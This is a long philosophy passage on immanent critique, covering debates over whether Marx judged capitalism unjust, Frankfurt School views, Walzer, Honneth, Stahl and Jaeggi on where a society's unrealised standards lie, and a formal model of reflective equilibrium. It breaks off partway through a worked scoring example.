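In *The Marxian Critique of Justice* (1972), the American philosopher Allen Wood argued that, contrary to what one would expect, Marx did not consider capitalism unjust by its own standard of justice. This set off a long dispute. *Did Marx really think that capitalism is unjust?* (Pleasants, 2022) reconstructs Wood's argument. For Marx, a society's standards of justice arise from its mode of production, the way it organises its economic life. In capitalism they are market principles such as self-ownership, free contract and equality before the law. To condemn the system as a whole, a critic would need a standard independent of every mode of production, and Wood says there is none. Nor can she borrow the standards of a communist society that does not yet exist. In Kain's summary of Wood, each epoch produces its own standard and generally lives up to it,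 and nobody may judge the epoch by any other.

If Wood is right, the most famous example of immanent critique fails as a charge of injustice, because capitalism meets its own standard. Marx's text gives Wood much support. Marx thinks that an employer who gets twice the value he pays for is lucky, but he calls this "by no means an injury to the seller". The German word translated as "injury" is *Unrecht*, and Pleasants agrees with Wood that "injustice" is a better translation. Marx also concedes that the matter looks quite different if one compares the whole capitalist class with the whole working class. But he says this comparison applies "standards entirely foreign to commodity production", whose own laws require us to consider each exchange by itself.

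Ziyad Husami replied in 1978 that Marx was being ironic when he wrote that the exchange was fair. Marx is certainly not neutral elsewhere in the chapter on accumulation, where he calls the surplus a tribute that capitalists exact from workers every year. He also compares the wage bargain to the old trick of a conqueror who buys goods from the conquered with money he has robbed them of. Wood answered that Marx could mock the exchange without thinking it unjust, and pointed to a reply to the economist Adolph Wagner in which Marx denied that the employer's gain was only a "robbery" of the worker. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Marx may have considered capitalism unjust while believing that he did not.

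Geras argues in *The Controversy about Marx and Justice* that the wage relation has two faces. In the market, the worker receives the full value of the labour power he sells, and no one cheats him. In the workplace, he works longer than it takes to produce the value of his wage. Wood emphasises the market, while Husami emphasises the workplace.

Husami also offered a standard by which Marx could have condemned what happens there. He argued that standards of justice depend on class as well as on the mode of production, so workers under capitalism can judge it by their own standards. He derived one from Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875). *Socialist Principles of Appropriative Justice* (2015) states it as "from each according to his ability, to each according to his contribution". Capitalism violates this principle because workers do not appropriate the surplus value they create.

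Criticising capitalism for failing to pay people in proportion to their labour may or may not be immanent, depending on whose practice is criticised. Workers' standards exist within capitalist society, but an employer can deny sharing them. Marx narrows this gap in the Critique of the Gotha Programme, where he says that a society which paid people in proportion to their labour would still be following a bourgeois principle but, unlike capitalism, would practise it. He then criticises the principle too. Workers differ in strength and in the number of children they support, so equal pay for equal labour leaves some much better off than others. He expects a later stage of communism to distribute goods by need. Marx therefore takes a standard from the market, imagines people keeping to it, and finds a reason to replace it. The inequality between workers does not alone justify distribution by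 need, since people might decide to let stronger workers keep their extra earnings, or might pay allowances for children.

Pleasants defends a reduced version of Wood's view. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein said that one can't say the standard metre bar in Paris is or isn't a metre long, because the bar defines what a metre is. Pleasants suggests that capitalism is likewise neither just nor unjust, because its rules are the standards its members use to judge justice. The comparison works only if capitalism supplies a single standard, but its defenders have relied on at least two: that exchange should be voluntary and equal, and that people come to own things by working. A society can meet one of these standards while failing the other.

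Pleasants rejects Wood's further claim that, for Marx, an institution really is just if it suits the prevailing mode of production. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, when slavery was driving capitalism's economic success. Pleasants objects that, by Wood's test, the abolitionists got rid of a just institution. A critic who equates a society's standards with whatever keeps its economy running will never find the economy at fault.

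Wood says that Marx still condemned capitalism because it starves, enslaves and alienates people, but that these are non-moral evils, comparable to illness. The philosophers Rodney Peffer and Michael Rosen doubt this distinction, because calling such things evils already condemns them morally. Pleasants thinks both sides overlook that suffering is unjust when a society inflicts it needlessly and could remedy it, unlike the suffering caused by an incurable disease. If so, the case against capitalism depends less on the rules of exchange than on whether people could live without the suffering it causes.

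### Horkheimer and Adorno on unkept promises

The Frankfurt School plainly drew on this side of Marx, whatever one makes of Finlayson's doubts about the descent from Hegel. Max Horkheimer, who directed the Institute for Social Research, set out the school's programme in "Traditional and Critical Theory" (1937). He describes a traditional theorist as someone who orders facts under general laws and takes the society she works in as given. A critical theorist regards that society as something people have made and could make differently. She takes seriously the ideas the middle class uses to explain its own order, such as free exchange, free competition and the harmony of interests. Horkheimer argues that if she thinks these ideas through, she will find that they conflict with themselves and with that order. For example, when firms compete freely, the winners can buy up the losers, which eventually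 reduces competition.

Horkheimer differs from Husami over what the critic can rely on. He did not think the working class's situation guaranteed correct knowledge, so the critic cannot simply adopt workers' standards. He spoke instead of a concern to abolish injustice, and of the idea of a rational society, which he thought was implicit in human work. He also saw that the ideals might not last. Virtues such as keeping one's word and judging for oneself suited an economy of independent proprietors, and he thought they were losing their basis as large firms and their managers took over.

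Adorno tried to explain how people can correctly apply an ideal to a case and still use it to criticise that case. His argument in *Negative Dialectics* (1966) concerns concepts in general, and freedom is one of his examples. When someone judges that a person is free, he says, the person has many qualities that the concept leaves out, but the concept also contains more than is true of her, because it draws on the idea of a condition in which people would have qualities that nobody has now.

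Marx's spinner is legally free because he may sell his labour-power or keep it. Yet people fought for freedom because they wanted some say over how they lived, and he has very little. A critic who points this out can use the lawyer's word, "freedom", without inventing a better one. Adorno adds that the comparison affects the concept as well as the person. The concept of freedom contradicts itself when applied to the people it covers, so the critic cannot assume that she already knows what complete freedom would be.

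A sceptic may object that "free" has a narrow legal sense and a vague hopeful one, and that Adorno conflates them. The objection is partly fair, because he gives no procedure for distinguishing what a concept promises from what a particular critic would like it to promise. But he can reply that a society that kept only the legal sense would have trouble explaining why anyone should value freedom. People accept institutions that claim to protect their freedom partly because of what the hopeful sense promises, so they have grounds for complaint when those institutions deliver only the legal minimum.

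Adorno applies the same reasoning to exchange. He says that critics of the exchange of equivalents want to realise the ideal of free and just exchange, which has so far served only as a pretext. If nobody had part of their labour withheld any longer, society would have gone beyond exchange as we know it. He warns against discarding the ideal of equality because it has served as a cover for injustice, since that would give people an excuse to return to older injustices that the strong did not bother to disguise. On this view, the standard exists before the society that would satisfy it, and fulfilling it would end the practice in which it arose. This is probably the tradition's best answer to the charge that immanent critics are conservative, though it applies only to ideals that people have professed.

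### Inside and outside a culture

In "Cultural Criticism and Society", a 1951 essay about how to criticise works of art, ideas and the culture they belong to, Adorno refuses to recommend purely immanent criticism. He calls external criticism "transcendent", and has in mind a critic who dismisses a whole culture as ideology, a set of beliefs and works that serve to disguise social power. Adorno objects that she claims a position outside society which nobody occupies, and that she discards what is worth keeping. A culture's promises of freedom and happiness may be false as descriptions, but they let people see that their lives fall short. A critic who wants to get rid of the whole culture also comes close to the barbarism she opposes.

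An immanent critic judges a work by what it sets out to do, and looks for places where its form and its meaning conflict. Adorno holds that the ideas in an ideology may be sound, and that its fault lies in claiming that they match reality. He therefore rates a work that shows its contradictions above one that hides them behind a false harmony. Suppose a novelist spends four hundred pages showing how poverty destroys a marriage, then reconciles the couple with an unexpected inheritance. An immanent critic needs no theory of what novels should be like to show that the ending contradicts the rest of the book.

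The critic can't explain from the novel alone why its ending appealed to the writer and his public, or why a better ending would leave real marriages as they were. For that she needs to know something about the society in which people write and buy novels. Adorno thinks that a critic who never looks beyond the work comes to treat the life of the mind as self-sufficient, when it depends on a division of labour that excludes most people from it. He also doubts that patient attention to an object must lead to the truth, as it would if Hegel had been right that thought and its object finally coincide. He concludes that the critic of culture has to both take part in culture and not take part in it.

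Two methods that are inadequate alone can be adequate together if the critic takes different things from each. She finds the standard in the work and brings from outside only her knowledge of causes, as Marx's true critic does with the Trinity. Adorno sometimes brings a verdict from outside as well, since he judges modern society when he explains it as a false whole. He should therefore explain what standard he is judging it by.

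### When a society stops professing ideals

The same essay raises a greater difficulty for the method. Adorno says there are no longer any ideologies in the proper sense. Instead he finds advertisements for the existing world, which merely reproduce it, and lies that nobody is expected to believe and that serve only to silence people. In *Minima Moralia* (1951), he describes the effect on irony. An ironist takes a thing as what it is claimed to be, and so has nothing to work with if things are claimed to be only what they are.

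In a 1954 essay on ideology, Adorno gives the hardest case, National Socialism. A critic can confront liberalism with its own truth because liberals make rational claims, for instance about individual freedom. Treating National Socialism this way would be naive, because inconsistency would not embarrass its leaders. Adorno recommends asking instead which psychological dispositions its propaganda exploits and whose interests it serves. This may be good advice, but it replaces criticism by a society's own standards with explanation. The meritocratic society shows the problem in a milder form. If its members stopped saying that talent should decide and said only that some people are born lucky, neither an internal critic nor an immanent critic who relied on professed ideals would have a broken promise to point to.

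Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, was more worried by societies that appear to keep their promises. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argues that advanced industrial society either rejects ideas that point beyond it or translates them into its own terms. If people come to understand freedom as a choice among brands and candidates, then a society with enough of both counts as free by their standard. It meets the ideal only because the ideal has become narrower. Revising a standard from within therefore need not improve it.

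Marcuse's answer is to compare a society with what it could do as well as with what it says. He starts from the judgements that human life is worth living, or can and ought to be made so, and that a given society has specific possibilities for improving life and specific means of realising them. On this view, a country that has the machinery to abolish hunger and most drudgery but preserves them deserves condemnation, even if it never promised to abolish them. Pleasants makes a similar point in the remark about needless and remediable suffering.

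The criticism remains immanent to the extent that the possibilities are facts about the society. But an economy that could end hunger could also build more weapons, and the fact that something is possible does not show that anyone should realise it. Marcuse has to choose among the possibilities by relying on his judgement about life being worth living. He concedes that a person can reject this judgement without making a logical error, but he thinks that doing so also means rejecting social theory. Marcuse also says that individuals must finally decide for themselves which of their needs are real, but only when they are free enough to give their own answer. Until then, the critic decides for them that some of their satisfactions are false, and contented people may reasonably ask what entitles the critic to do so. At the end of the book, Marcuse looks for opposition among outcasts and the unemployed,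 and admits that the theory cannot promise success.

Adorno relied on something more elementary, the experience of suffering. In *Negative Dialectics* he writes that we know from physical suffering itself that it ought not to be and that things should be different. He adds that Hitler has imposed a new categorical imperative on human beings, to arrange their thoughts and actions so that Auschwitz does not happen again. The phrase comes from Kant, for whom a categorical imperative binds every rational being regardless of what she wants. Kant thought he could derive his from reason, but Adorno refuses to derive the new one from anything and thinks it would be an outrage to treat it as needing an argument.

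### Criticising from the bad alone

Many readers have thought that Adorno is not entitled to call his society bad, because he also holds that a thoroughly bad society damages its members' ideas of the good, so that nobody living in it can know what a good life would be. Fabian Freyenhagen, in *Adorno's Practical Philosophy* (2013), replies that this objection assumes a critic must derive her knowledge of the bad from knowledge of the good. He attributes to Adorno the view that people can know the bad, or part of it, without knowing the good, and that this knowledge is enough to support both criticism and resistance. Adorno said something similar in his 1963 lectures on moral philosophy, where he told his students that we may not know what humanity is, but we know very well what is inhuman.

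For example, a man who burns his hand on a stove knows that something is wrong and what to do about it without a theory of flourishing. Someone may object that he is comparing the burn with the good of an unburned hand. Freyenhagen can accept that the absence of an evil is good in this thin sense, because the man learns from it only that the burning should stop, not how to live afterwards.

Not all pain is like the burn, however. A patient in surgery or an athlete in training may not want the pain to stop. The critic has to separate such cases from the suffering that a society should end, and the obvious way is to ask whether the suffering serves some good that makes it worth bearing. On Freyenhagen's reading, Adorno can avoid this question in extreme cases, because nobody has to weigh the benefits of a death camp before condemning it. The spinning mill is harder for him. If closing it would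 spare the workers twelve-hour days but leave them without wages, each choice involves an evil, and the critic needs a way to decide which is worse.

This kind of criticism does not depend on what a society professes, so it applies to openly brutal societies as well as contented ones. It also departs somewhat from immanent critique, because the suffering occurs within a society but the claim that it ought to stop need not come from that society's standards. It guides the revision of standards much as the modest version of determinate negation does, in which a failure rules out some successors without selecting one. A critic who knows only that the spinners' exhaustion is bad can reject any arrangement that reproduces it, but she cannot tell whether the workers should own the mill, work shorter days for the same employer, or leave the spinning to machines.

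## Walzer, Honneth, Stahl and Jaeggi: where a society's unrealised standards are found

Adorno could condemn the spinners' exhaustion without saying how they ought to live. Four contemporary philosophers want immanent critics to do more. They think a society contains standards its members have not lived up to, or have not even noticed, and that a critic can use these to say in what direction it should change. They disagree about where to find these standards. Michael Walzer looks at the meanings people share, Axel Honneth at the principles behind their institutions, Titus Stahl at the ways they hold one another to account, and Rahel Jaeggi at the problems their way of life exists to solve.

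### Walzer: reinterpreting what people already believe

The American political theorist Michael Walzer regards social criticism as a continuation of ordinary complaint. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), he suspects that philosophers who hope to discover or invent moral principles mostly arrive at things people already knew. He thinks critics should instead interpret the morality their community has, which is rich and untidy enough to support more than one reading.

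Walzer's model is the Hebrew prophet Amos, who attacked rich Israelites for oppressing the poor while they kept up their festivals and sacrifices. His listeners already believed that the laws protecting the poor and the laws of ritual both came from God. Amos told them that God hated their feasts and wanted justice. He added no new law but gave the laws protecting the poor more weight than those of ritual, so people who had thought themselves pious no longer appeared so.

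As Stahl explains, Walzer sees two ways for such a critic to proceed. She can expose tensions within shared norms, which may transform the norms as well as apply them. She can also hold the powerful to their own description of their society, which they have to make better than the reality because they use norms to justify their position.

Walzer's opponents call him a conventionalist, someone who makes justice depend on whatever a community thinks. He invited the charge in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), where he says that a society is just if its members live faithfully by their shared understandings, even when those understandings support a caste system. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that justice should be our critic and not our mirror. Stahl objects that Walzer treats the dominant interpretation of a practice as the accepted one, and that few modern practices rest on a single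 foundation everyone accepts. According to *Die Normativität der immanenten Kritik*, Oliver Krüger's 2014 review of Jaeggi's main book, she makes the related point that it is hard to tell an insider's standpoint from an outsider's in a plural society.

Walzer has some good answers. If the lower castes resent their position, there is no shared understanding to be faithful to, and he says a just society must then give people ways to pursue the disagreement. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he also accepts a minimal morality, common to all societies, that rules out such things as murder and gross cruelty. And Amos was not voicing the dominant interpretation, since the priest at Bethel told him to prophesy elsewhere.

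But if Amos was right and the priest wrong, something other than agreement made him right. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor suggests that a new interpretation is an advance if it expresses people's norms more richly, deals better with objections, or helps the practice to keep working. Stahl asks why a community should accept these tests when it could prefer the interpretation most faithful to its ancestors' intentions, as the priest might well have done. Walzer's minimal morality does not settle this either, because it condemns only the worst cases, and a critic who uses it relies on a standard that holds whatever her community thinks.

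Walzer may not be an immanent critic at all. Alexei Procyshyn, in a review of Stahl's book *Immanent Critique*, objects that Stahl counts Walzer and Taylor as immanent critics although they embrace internal criticism. Amos is a borderline case. He asked people to keep laws they already had, as an internal critic would, but they could not do so without changing their idea of what the laws were chiefly for.

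### Honneth: principles that mean more than their present use

Axel Honneth, who directed the Institute for Social Research from 2001 to 2018, wants to base critique on something firmer than a community's opinions about itself. Stahl quotes him as saying that critics may use only principles that "have already taken some form in the present social order". A principle takes form in an institution when people must rely on it to take part. A man who demands a promotion because he has earned it relies on the principle that achievement deserves reward, whatever he says about that principle in the abstract.

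Honneth develops this idea from Hegel's account of recognition. In *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992), he argues that people need love from those close to them, respect as bearers of equal rights, and esteem for what they contribute. In modern societies they look for these mainly in family and friendship, in law, and in work. He thinks each principle has a "surplus of validity", meaning that it covers more than people currently apply it to.

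Honneth's example in *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003) is housework. Modern societies claim to reward people for what they achieve, but for a long time they counted mainly men's paid work as achievement and regarded raising children as something women did by nature. A woman who demands esteem for this work appeals to the same principle that her husband's employer uses to set his salary. If she succeeds, people's idea of what counts as an achievement will change.

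The critic finds such a surplus by reconstruction, asking which principle people use to justify an institution and then looking for those who feel wrongly denied recognition under it. Their sense of injury is a clue to where the principle and its application diverge. Honneth adds a "genealogical reservation", which requires the critic to check whether an ideal has kept its meaning in use. Workers once demanded self-realisation from their employers, for example, but Honneth thinks employers now demand it from workers.

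People can extend a principle in several directions. They could widen the achievement principle to include care, or narrow it to whatever customers will pay for. Present institutions also embody inherited privilege, which Honneth does not want anyone to extend. He therefore needs an account of progress to distinguish changes that fulfil a principle from those that distort it. For Honneth, a change is progressive if it brings more people into relations of recognition, or lets them gain recognition for more sides of their personalities. Critics such as Amy Allen, in *The End of Progress* (2016), object that he takes these measures from modern European societies and then uses them to show that those societies are an advance on earlier ones.

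Honneth can reply that anyone who criticises modern institutions from inside must believe in some progress. A woman who demands equal esteem relies on earlier people having won equal rights, so she has to regard that victory as a gain, though she need not believe that history was bound to go this way. This is a fair answer to someone who already values equal rights, but it gives someone who regrets them no reason to change his mind. That puts Honneth closer to Walzer than he would like to be. Procyshyn reports that Stahl similarly concludes that recognition plays much the same role for Honneth as the values of a tradition do for Taylor.

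Habermas looks for standards that do not depend on any one tradition. He argues that people who try to reach agreement by talking must already accept certain rules, such as not excluding a possible argument without considering it. On his view, a critic can therefore find these standards by analysing what communication presupposes. Stahl objects that Habermas largely leaves open how such formal rules could support criticism of particular institutions.

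### Stahl: rules that nobody has to state

Stahl thinks that none of these accounts properly explains how a hidden standard exists in a practice. He approaches the question through Wittgenstein's puzzle about what it is to follow a rule.

Someone who uses the word "sweet" for puddings and for kind people follows a rule, since she would be making a mistake if she used it to describe the height of a building. But it is hard to say what makes this the rule she follows. Her past behaviour fits countless rules that differ only in cases she has not met yet, and it doesn't show what she ought to do. Her own idea of the rule can't settle the matter either. She can't picture every possible case, and if she states the rule in general terms, perhaps by saying that sweet people are friendly, she needs a further rule for "friendly". If she relies on a feeling that the word fits, she can't distinguish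 being right from seeming right. Since people do speak meaningfully, Stahl concludes that a practice must contain rules that go beyond both behaviour and belief. An immanent critic needs rules of this kind.

Stahl finds these standards in relations between people, drawing on the American philosopher Robert Brandom. On his definition, a norm exists in a community when each member recognises every other member as entitled to criticise or sanction him for departing from it. Members need not be able to say what the norm is, but they must also judge one another's criticisms, so that someone who criticises the wrong things is criticised himself.

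In a hypothetical factory, all the workers say that everyone should look out for himself. But when one of them works so fast that the foreman raises the targets, the others tell him off, and he accepts that they have the right to. They also tell off anyone who scolds a sick man for being slow. Their rule is roughly that the strong should not make life harder for the weak, though none of them would put it that way and some of them break it every week. Stahl mentions sociological findings that members of subordinate groups often describe their own practices in the terms of dominant groups, while their practical reactions, for instance to acts of working-class solidarity, follow quite different principles.

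The critic therefore has to watch who criticises whom, and for what, and then work out which rule best makes sense of these reactions. She may find several conflicting rules. Stahl counts this as an advantage of his account over Walzer's, because Stahl does not have to assume that a practice has one consistent set of norms.

It is less clear how far these rules can go beyond what people believe. The factory workers have reacted to a limited number of cases, and their reactions fit many rules, just as the speaker's past uses of "sweet" did. Some of those rules would protect a man who is slow because he drinks, and others would not. Stahl answers that members also recognise one another's authority to settle disputed cases, and that settling them gives the norm content no member had in mind beforehand. This explains how a rule can go beyond what any individual believes. But if no worker would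 ever object to tormenting the drinker, Stahl has no basis for saying that their rule protects him.

Stahl raises a related case in which the members of a community profess gender equality, yet never object when someone treats a woman badly and sometimes approve. By his definition their immanent norm is discrimination, and what they say is better than the rule they follow. He accepts this consequence. A theory of immanent critique, he says, identifies one source of norms and does not settle what people should do all things considered, so moral reasons can outweigh a norm like this one. But then his critic must sometimes find her decisive reasons outside the community's immanent norms.

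Procyshyn thinks Stahl has shown conclusively that critics who rely on practices cannot avoid the puzzle about rules, but Procyshyn is still unsure what it means to call a norm immanent. He also praises an idea from the end of the book, that people may hold the right values but be unable to rationally accept the processes that turned those values into institutions.

### Jaeggi: forms of life as attempts to solve problems

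The Berlin philosopher Rahel Jaeggi starts from a different point in *Critique of Forms of Life* (English translation 2018). She thinks public argument cannot confine itself to what is just and leave ways of living to individual choice, as Rawls and other liberal philosophers, along with Habermas, say it should. As Todd Hedrick explains in a review of the book, she points out that public decisions already shape how people live, through things like traffic patterns and child-rearing practices, whether or not anyone argues about them.

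Jaeggi proposes to criticise forms of life, such as the nuclear family or the life of a white-collar professional. Susen (2022), in *Between forms of life and immanent criticism*, quotes her description of them as bundles of social practices "geared to solving problems". They last longer than lifestyles, which change with fashion, and their rules are less strict than those of institutions, whose rules are often written into law. One person usually takes part in several. Hedrick imagines a married former army doctor in a retirement community outside Dallas, who takes part in military, professional, suburban and family forms of life at once.

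Jaeggi finds the standard for judging a form of life in the problem it addresses. People bring up children or organise a city in a certain way because earlier ways no longer worked. The critic asks whether the present way works, which is both a factual and an evaluative question. A family whose children are healthy but terrified of their parents, for example, does not work as a family. Hedrick notes that this criticism differs from a charge of hypocrisy. Members of a hypocritical society could close the gap between their values and their conduct, whereas in the cases that interest Jaeggi, people fail because of how their practices function.

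Jaeggi argues that people describe their problems in a vocabulary that their form of life gives them, so she refuses to list the problems that every society has to solve and grade each form of life on its results. A quarrelling couple in an age of arranged marriages may worry about the alliance between their two families, while a modern couple worries about whether they are still in love. A critic therefore has no neutral description of "the problem of marriage" with which to compare the two solutions directly.

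Jaeggi therefore turns to second-order problems, which are faults in the way people deal with their problems. If a town has too few nurseries, its families have a first-order problem, and they may solve it by building more. They also have a second-order problem if they regard looking after children as a natural gift of mothers, because they will then see an exhausted mother as a woman who lacks the gift and will not realise that anyone needs a nursery.

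In a later article, *Oppressive Forms of Life* (2024), Stahl explains that for Jaeggi a form of life is in crisis when it has a second-order problem as well as a practical contradiction. The second-order problem is that the norm that helps cause the failure also shapes how people understand it, so they keep demanding compliance or proposing other remedies that fail to help or make things worse. To get out of the crisis, they have to revise the norm and their understanding of the problem and its possible solutions. Jaeggi calls this a learning process, and she calls anything in the form of life that systematically prevents it a blockage to learning. Her main example is ideology.

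Krüger reports that Jaeggi's critic, like Marx's true critic, needs a theory to show that a contradiction is systematic. Jaeggi's three models are Hegel's account of civil society, parts of Marx's critique of capitalism, and the conversation between a psychoanalyst and a patient.

### A society organised around work

Hegel's example best shows what the theory requires. In the *Elements of the Philosophy of Right*, he describes how a market economy pulls people out of the families that once supported them and leaves them to live by their own work. Work also gives them honour, because a person who supports herself and belongs to a trade counts as somebody. The norm is that each person should earn both her living and her social standing through paid work, and it includes a promise that anyone willing to work can.

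Hegel thinks that poverty grows when this economy is running well. Producers expand, compete and divide work into narrower tasks. Wealth accumulates, while workers become tied to a single kind of job and defenceless when demand for it falls. Those who lose their work lose their honour as well as their wages, and some form what he calls a rabble, people who no longer feel that the society is theirs. He considers two remedies and rejects both. If the rich or a charity keep the poor alive, the poor receive a living without working for it, which violates the society's principle and their own self-respect. If someone gives them work, they add to a supply of goods that already exceeds what people can buy.

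If this is right, people violate the norm by following it. A worker who tries to earn his place by outproducing his colleagues may help his employer do without one of them. The second-order problem comes from the link between work and standing. In a society where earning a living proves a person's worth, people naturally blame unemployment on the unemployed. The unemployed are told to train and try harder, and those who do may well find jobs, but if the number of jobs stays the same, they only take jobs that others would have had. Those still out of work then seem to confirm that some people are not trying.

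The weak point is Hegel's economics. If a government pays people to nurse or teach, they spend their wages in the shops without adding to the unsold goods, so his second remedy is better than he thought. Unemployment in West Germany was about one per cent for much of the 1960s. An internal critic can argue from such cases that the promise was feasible and that later governments failed to keep it. Jaeggi's side can answer that those figures left out the many wives who did unpaid work at home, and whose income and standing depended largely on their husbands' jobs. On this view, West Germany came close to keeping the promise partly because the promise did not extend to these women. Neither point is decisive. Hegel's argument does not show that a society of this kind cannot include everyone for long, which it would have to do to establish a practical contradiction.

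Suppose, though, that somebody did establish it. People could respond in several ways:

| Response | What happens to the norm |
|---|---|
| Train the unemployed and urge them to compete | It stays as it was |
| Have the state employ everyone who cannot find a job | The duty to earn one's living gains a matching right to a job |
| Pay and honour people for raising children or nursing relatives | "Work" covers more than the market pays for |
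| Shorten the working week | Each person may claim a share of the available work, and no more |
| Pay everyone an income with no conditions | Living and standing no longer depend on work |
| Tell the unemployed that nobody owes them a place | The promise of inclusion disappears |

The critic can rule out some of these by going back to the original problem of how people who can no longer rely on their families are to support themselves and count as members of society. Withdrawing the promise removes the contradiction but leaves that problem unsolved. Training alone does not solve it either if jobs are scarce. The other four remain, and Jaeggi's view allows for this. Krüger reports that she expects a range of good solutions, which people have to try out and correct, and calls her position an experimental pluralism.

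### Whose problem is it?

Which solutions Jaeggi's method can support depends on how the critic describes the problem. Hedrick doubts that it could support a "post-work" society, in which people meet their basic needs and no longer look to careers for self-worth. He thinks this skips the problem of making work function instead of solving it. Describing the problem as one of *work* excludes an unconditional income from the start, but if the problem was how people without family support can live and belong, such an income is as direct an answer as any other in the table.

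The same uncertainty affects the boundaries of a form of life. Hedrick points out that for Hegel civil society is only one part of modern ethical life, which also includes a public authority to manage the economy and associations that give people a sense of belonging. If these can deal with unemployment, the market has a defect but the society as a whole is not in crisis. Jaeggi treats civil society as a form of life in its own right, which makes it easier to say that it is failing. Hedrick also mentions the opioid epidemic in the rural United States, which might come from a contradiction in rural life, from one in the drug industry that happens to harm rural people, or from bad public policy. The choice of diagnosis affects which norm, if any, should be revised.

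Hedrick does not call this a weakness in the theory, since it may reflect how things are. Societies are complicated, and the two sides disagree about real connections that they can investigate. If pill sales rose first where companies marketed hardest, for instance, that would count against blaming rural life. This reply works when the disagreement is about causes, but less well when both sides agree on the causes and disagree about whether to test the market or the whole society, because no further fact about pills or jobs will settle that question.

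In *Oppressive Forms of Life*, Stahl worries about who gets to describe a form of life's problems. For Jaeggi, a difficulty becomes a crisis only when people understand it as a challenge to their form of life. But some members have more information than others and more influence over what counts as a problem. In a work society, people with secure jobs write the newspapers and design the training schemes, and they may sincerely see no crisis even though the unemployed are living through one. A form of life can then appear to work well because the people it fails have no say in what "working well" means.

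He suggests two ways for a critic to respond. She can argue that every form of life depends on a kind of freedom to take part in interpreting it, so excluding some members damages it by its own standard. Or she can openly side with the oppressed and start from their understanding of the situation. The first keeps the standard immanent, but she has to show that people cannot share a form of life without this freedom, even though many hierarchies have lasted for centuries. If she takes sides, she gives up the claim to speak for a standard that all members share.

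Krüger thinks that Jaeggi makes critics wait too long. She judges how people learn rather than what they value, so her critic can object to a norm only once a crisis or a blockage appears. He would let critics attack some norms directly, such as the right of the stronger or the belief that misfortune is fate, if they can show that these norms hide people's suffering. He includes the orientation to achievement among them, so he could criticise the work society even during full employment. To do so, he would need evidence that people overlook suffering because they prize achievement. He would also have to assume that hidden suffering counts against a norm, an assumption Adorno thought nobody should have to argue for.

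## Reflective equilibrium: adjusting principles and judgements to each other

If Jaeggi is right about the work society, its members still have several possible remedies and no rule for choosing among them. Philosophers outside the Frankfurt tradition have a method for such choices called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements to each other until they cohere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Like immanent critique, it starts from standards people already hold and allows them to change, so it is the obvious rival account of how standards can be revised from within.

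### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked what justifies the rules of logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman observed that we justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify a rule by showing that it yields inferences we accept. He thought this circle was harmless. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep.

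For example, older logicians inferred "some A are B" from "all A are B". This works for dogs and mammals. But "all trespassers will be prosecuted" does not imply "some trespassers will be prosecuted", since there may never be any trespassers. Logicians could have kept the rule and accepted the odd inference, but modern logicians amended the rule so that it applies only when there are some A.

John Rawls brought the method into ethics. According to Cath's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2016), Rawls introduced the name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but had already advocated essentially the same method. Rawls is a less external critic than his principle about the worst off suggests, because he defends it partly by its fit with convictions his readers already have.

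Rawls begins with considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. A man whose father has just died, for example, is badly placed to judge whether inheritance tax is fair, because he is grieving and may stand to inherit. In a 1951 article, Rawls also required that people not reach these judgements by consciously applying a principle. A seminar handout, *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), points out that he later dropped this requirement. The requirement was understandable, since a judgement derived from a principle gives that principle no independent support. But people also have firm convictions about general matters, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, and Rawls came to allow considered judgements at every level of generality.

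The person then looks for principles that would account for her judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she amends the principle or drops the judgement, depending on which she is more confident about after reflection. The change may create new conflicts, so she goes back and forth until nothing needs changing. Even her firmest convictions, which Rawls calls "provisional fixed points", remain open to revision.

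A person who only tidies up her initial opinions reaches a narrow equilibrium. Rawls preferred a wide one, which the American philosopher Norman Daniels worked out in a 1979 article. To reach it, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories on subjects such as human psychology and how societies work. Daniels adds that the background theories need some support of their own. If a woman defends inheritance by saying that society depends on family property, but believes this only because she is convinced that inheritance is right, her theory of society adds no support to that conviction.

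### Scoring an equilibrium

Critics have long complained that words like "cohere" and "adjust" are too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered with a formal model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed list of sentences on some topic and the logical relations between them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Three scores measure how good her position is:

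- Account measures how closely her commitments match what the theory implies.
- Systematicity is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences.
- Faithfulness measures how many of her initial commitments she has kept.

Each score has a weight, the weights add up to one, and the weighted sum is the value of the agent's position. The agent first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest value. Then she holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest value. She alternates until neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the value never falls and that the process always ends.

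Suppose a woman has four judgements about merit and inheritance and is considering two principles. The simple one is that nobody should be better off because of the family they were born into. The two-part one is that employers and universities should not favour anyone because of their family, and that parents may leave their children a home but not a fortune.

| Her judgement | Simple principle | Two-part principle |
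|---|---|---|
| It is unfair to hire the owner's nephew over a better applicant | Agrees | Agrees |
| It is unfair to admit a donor's son over a better applicant | Agrees | Agrees |
| It is unfair for one man to inherit fifty million pounds | Agrees | Agrees |
| It is fair for a woman to inherit her parents' modest house | Disagrees | Agrees |

The simple principle and the two halves of the other bring the total to seven sentences. To calculate account, one adds a point for each judgement that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication she has not yet accepted. One then divides the sum by seven, squares the result and subtracts that square from one. The simple principle contradicts her judgement about the house and has three implications she has not yet accepted (itself, the rule for employers and universities, and the denial that parents may leave a home), so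 its account is 1 − (1.9/7)², or 0.926. The two-part principle also has three such implications but contradicts none of her judgements, so its account is 1 − (0.9/7)², or 0.983.

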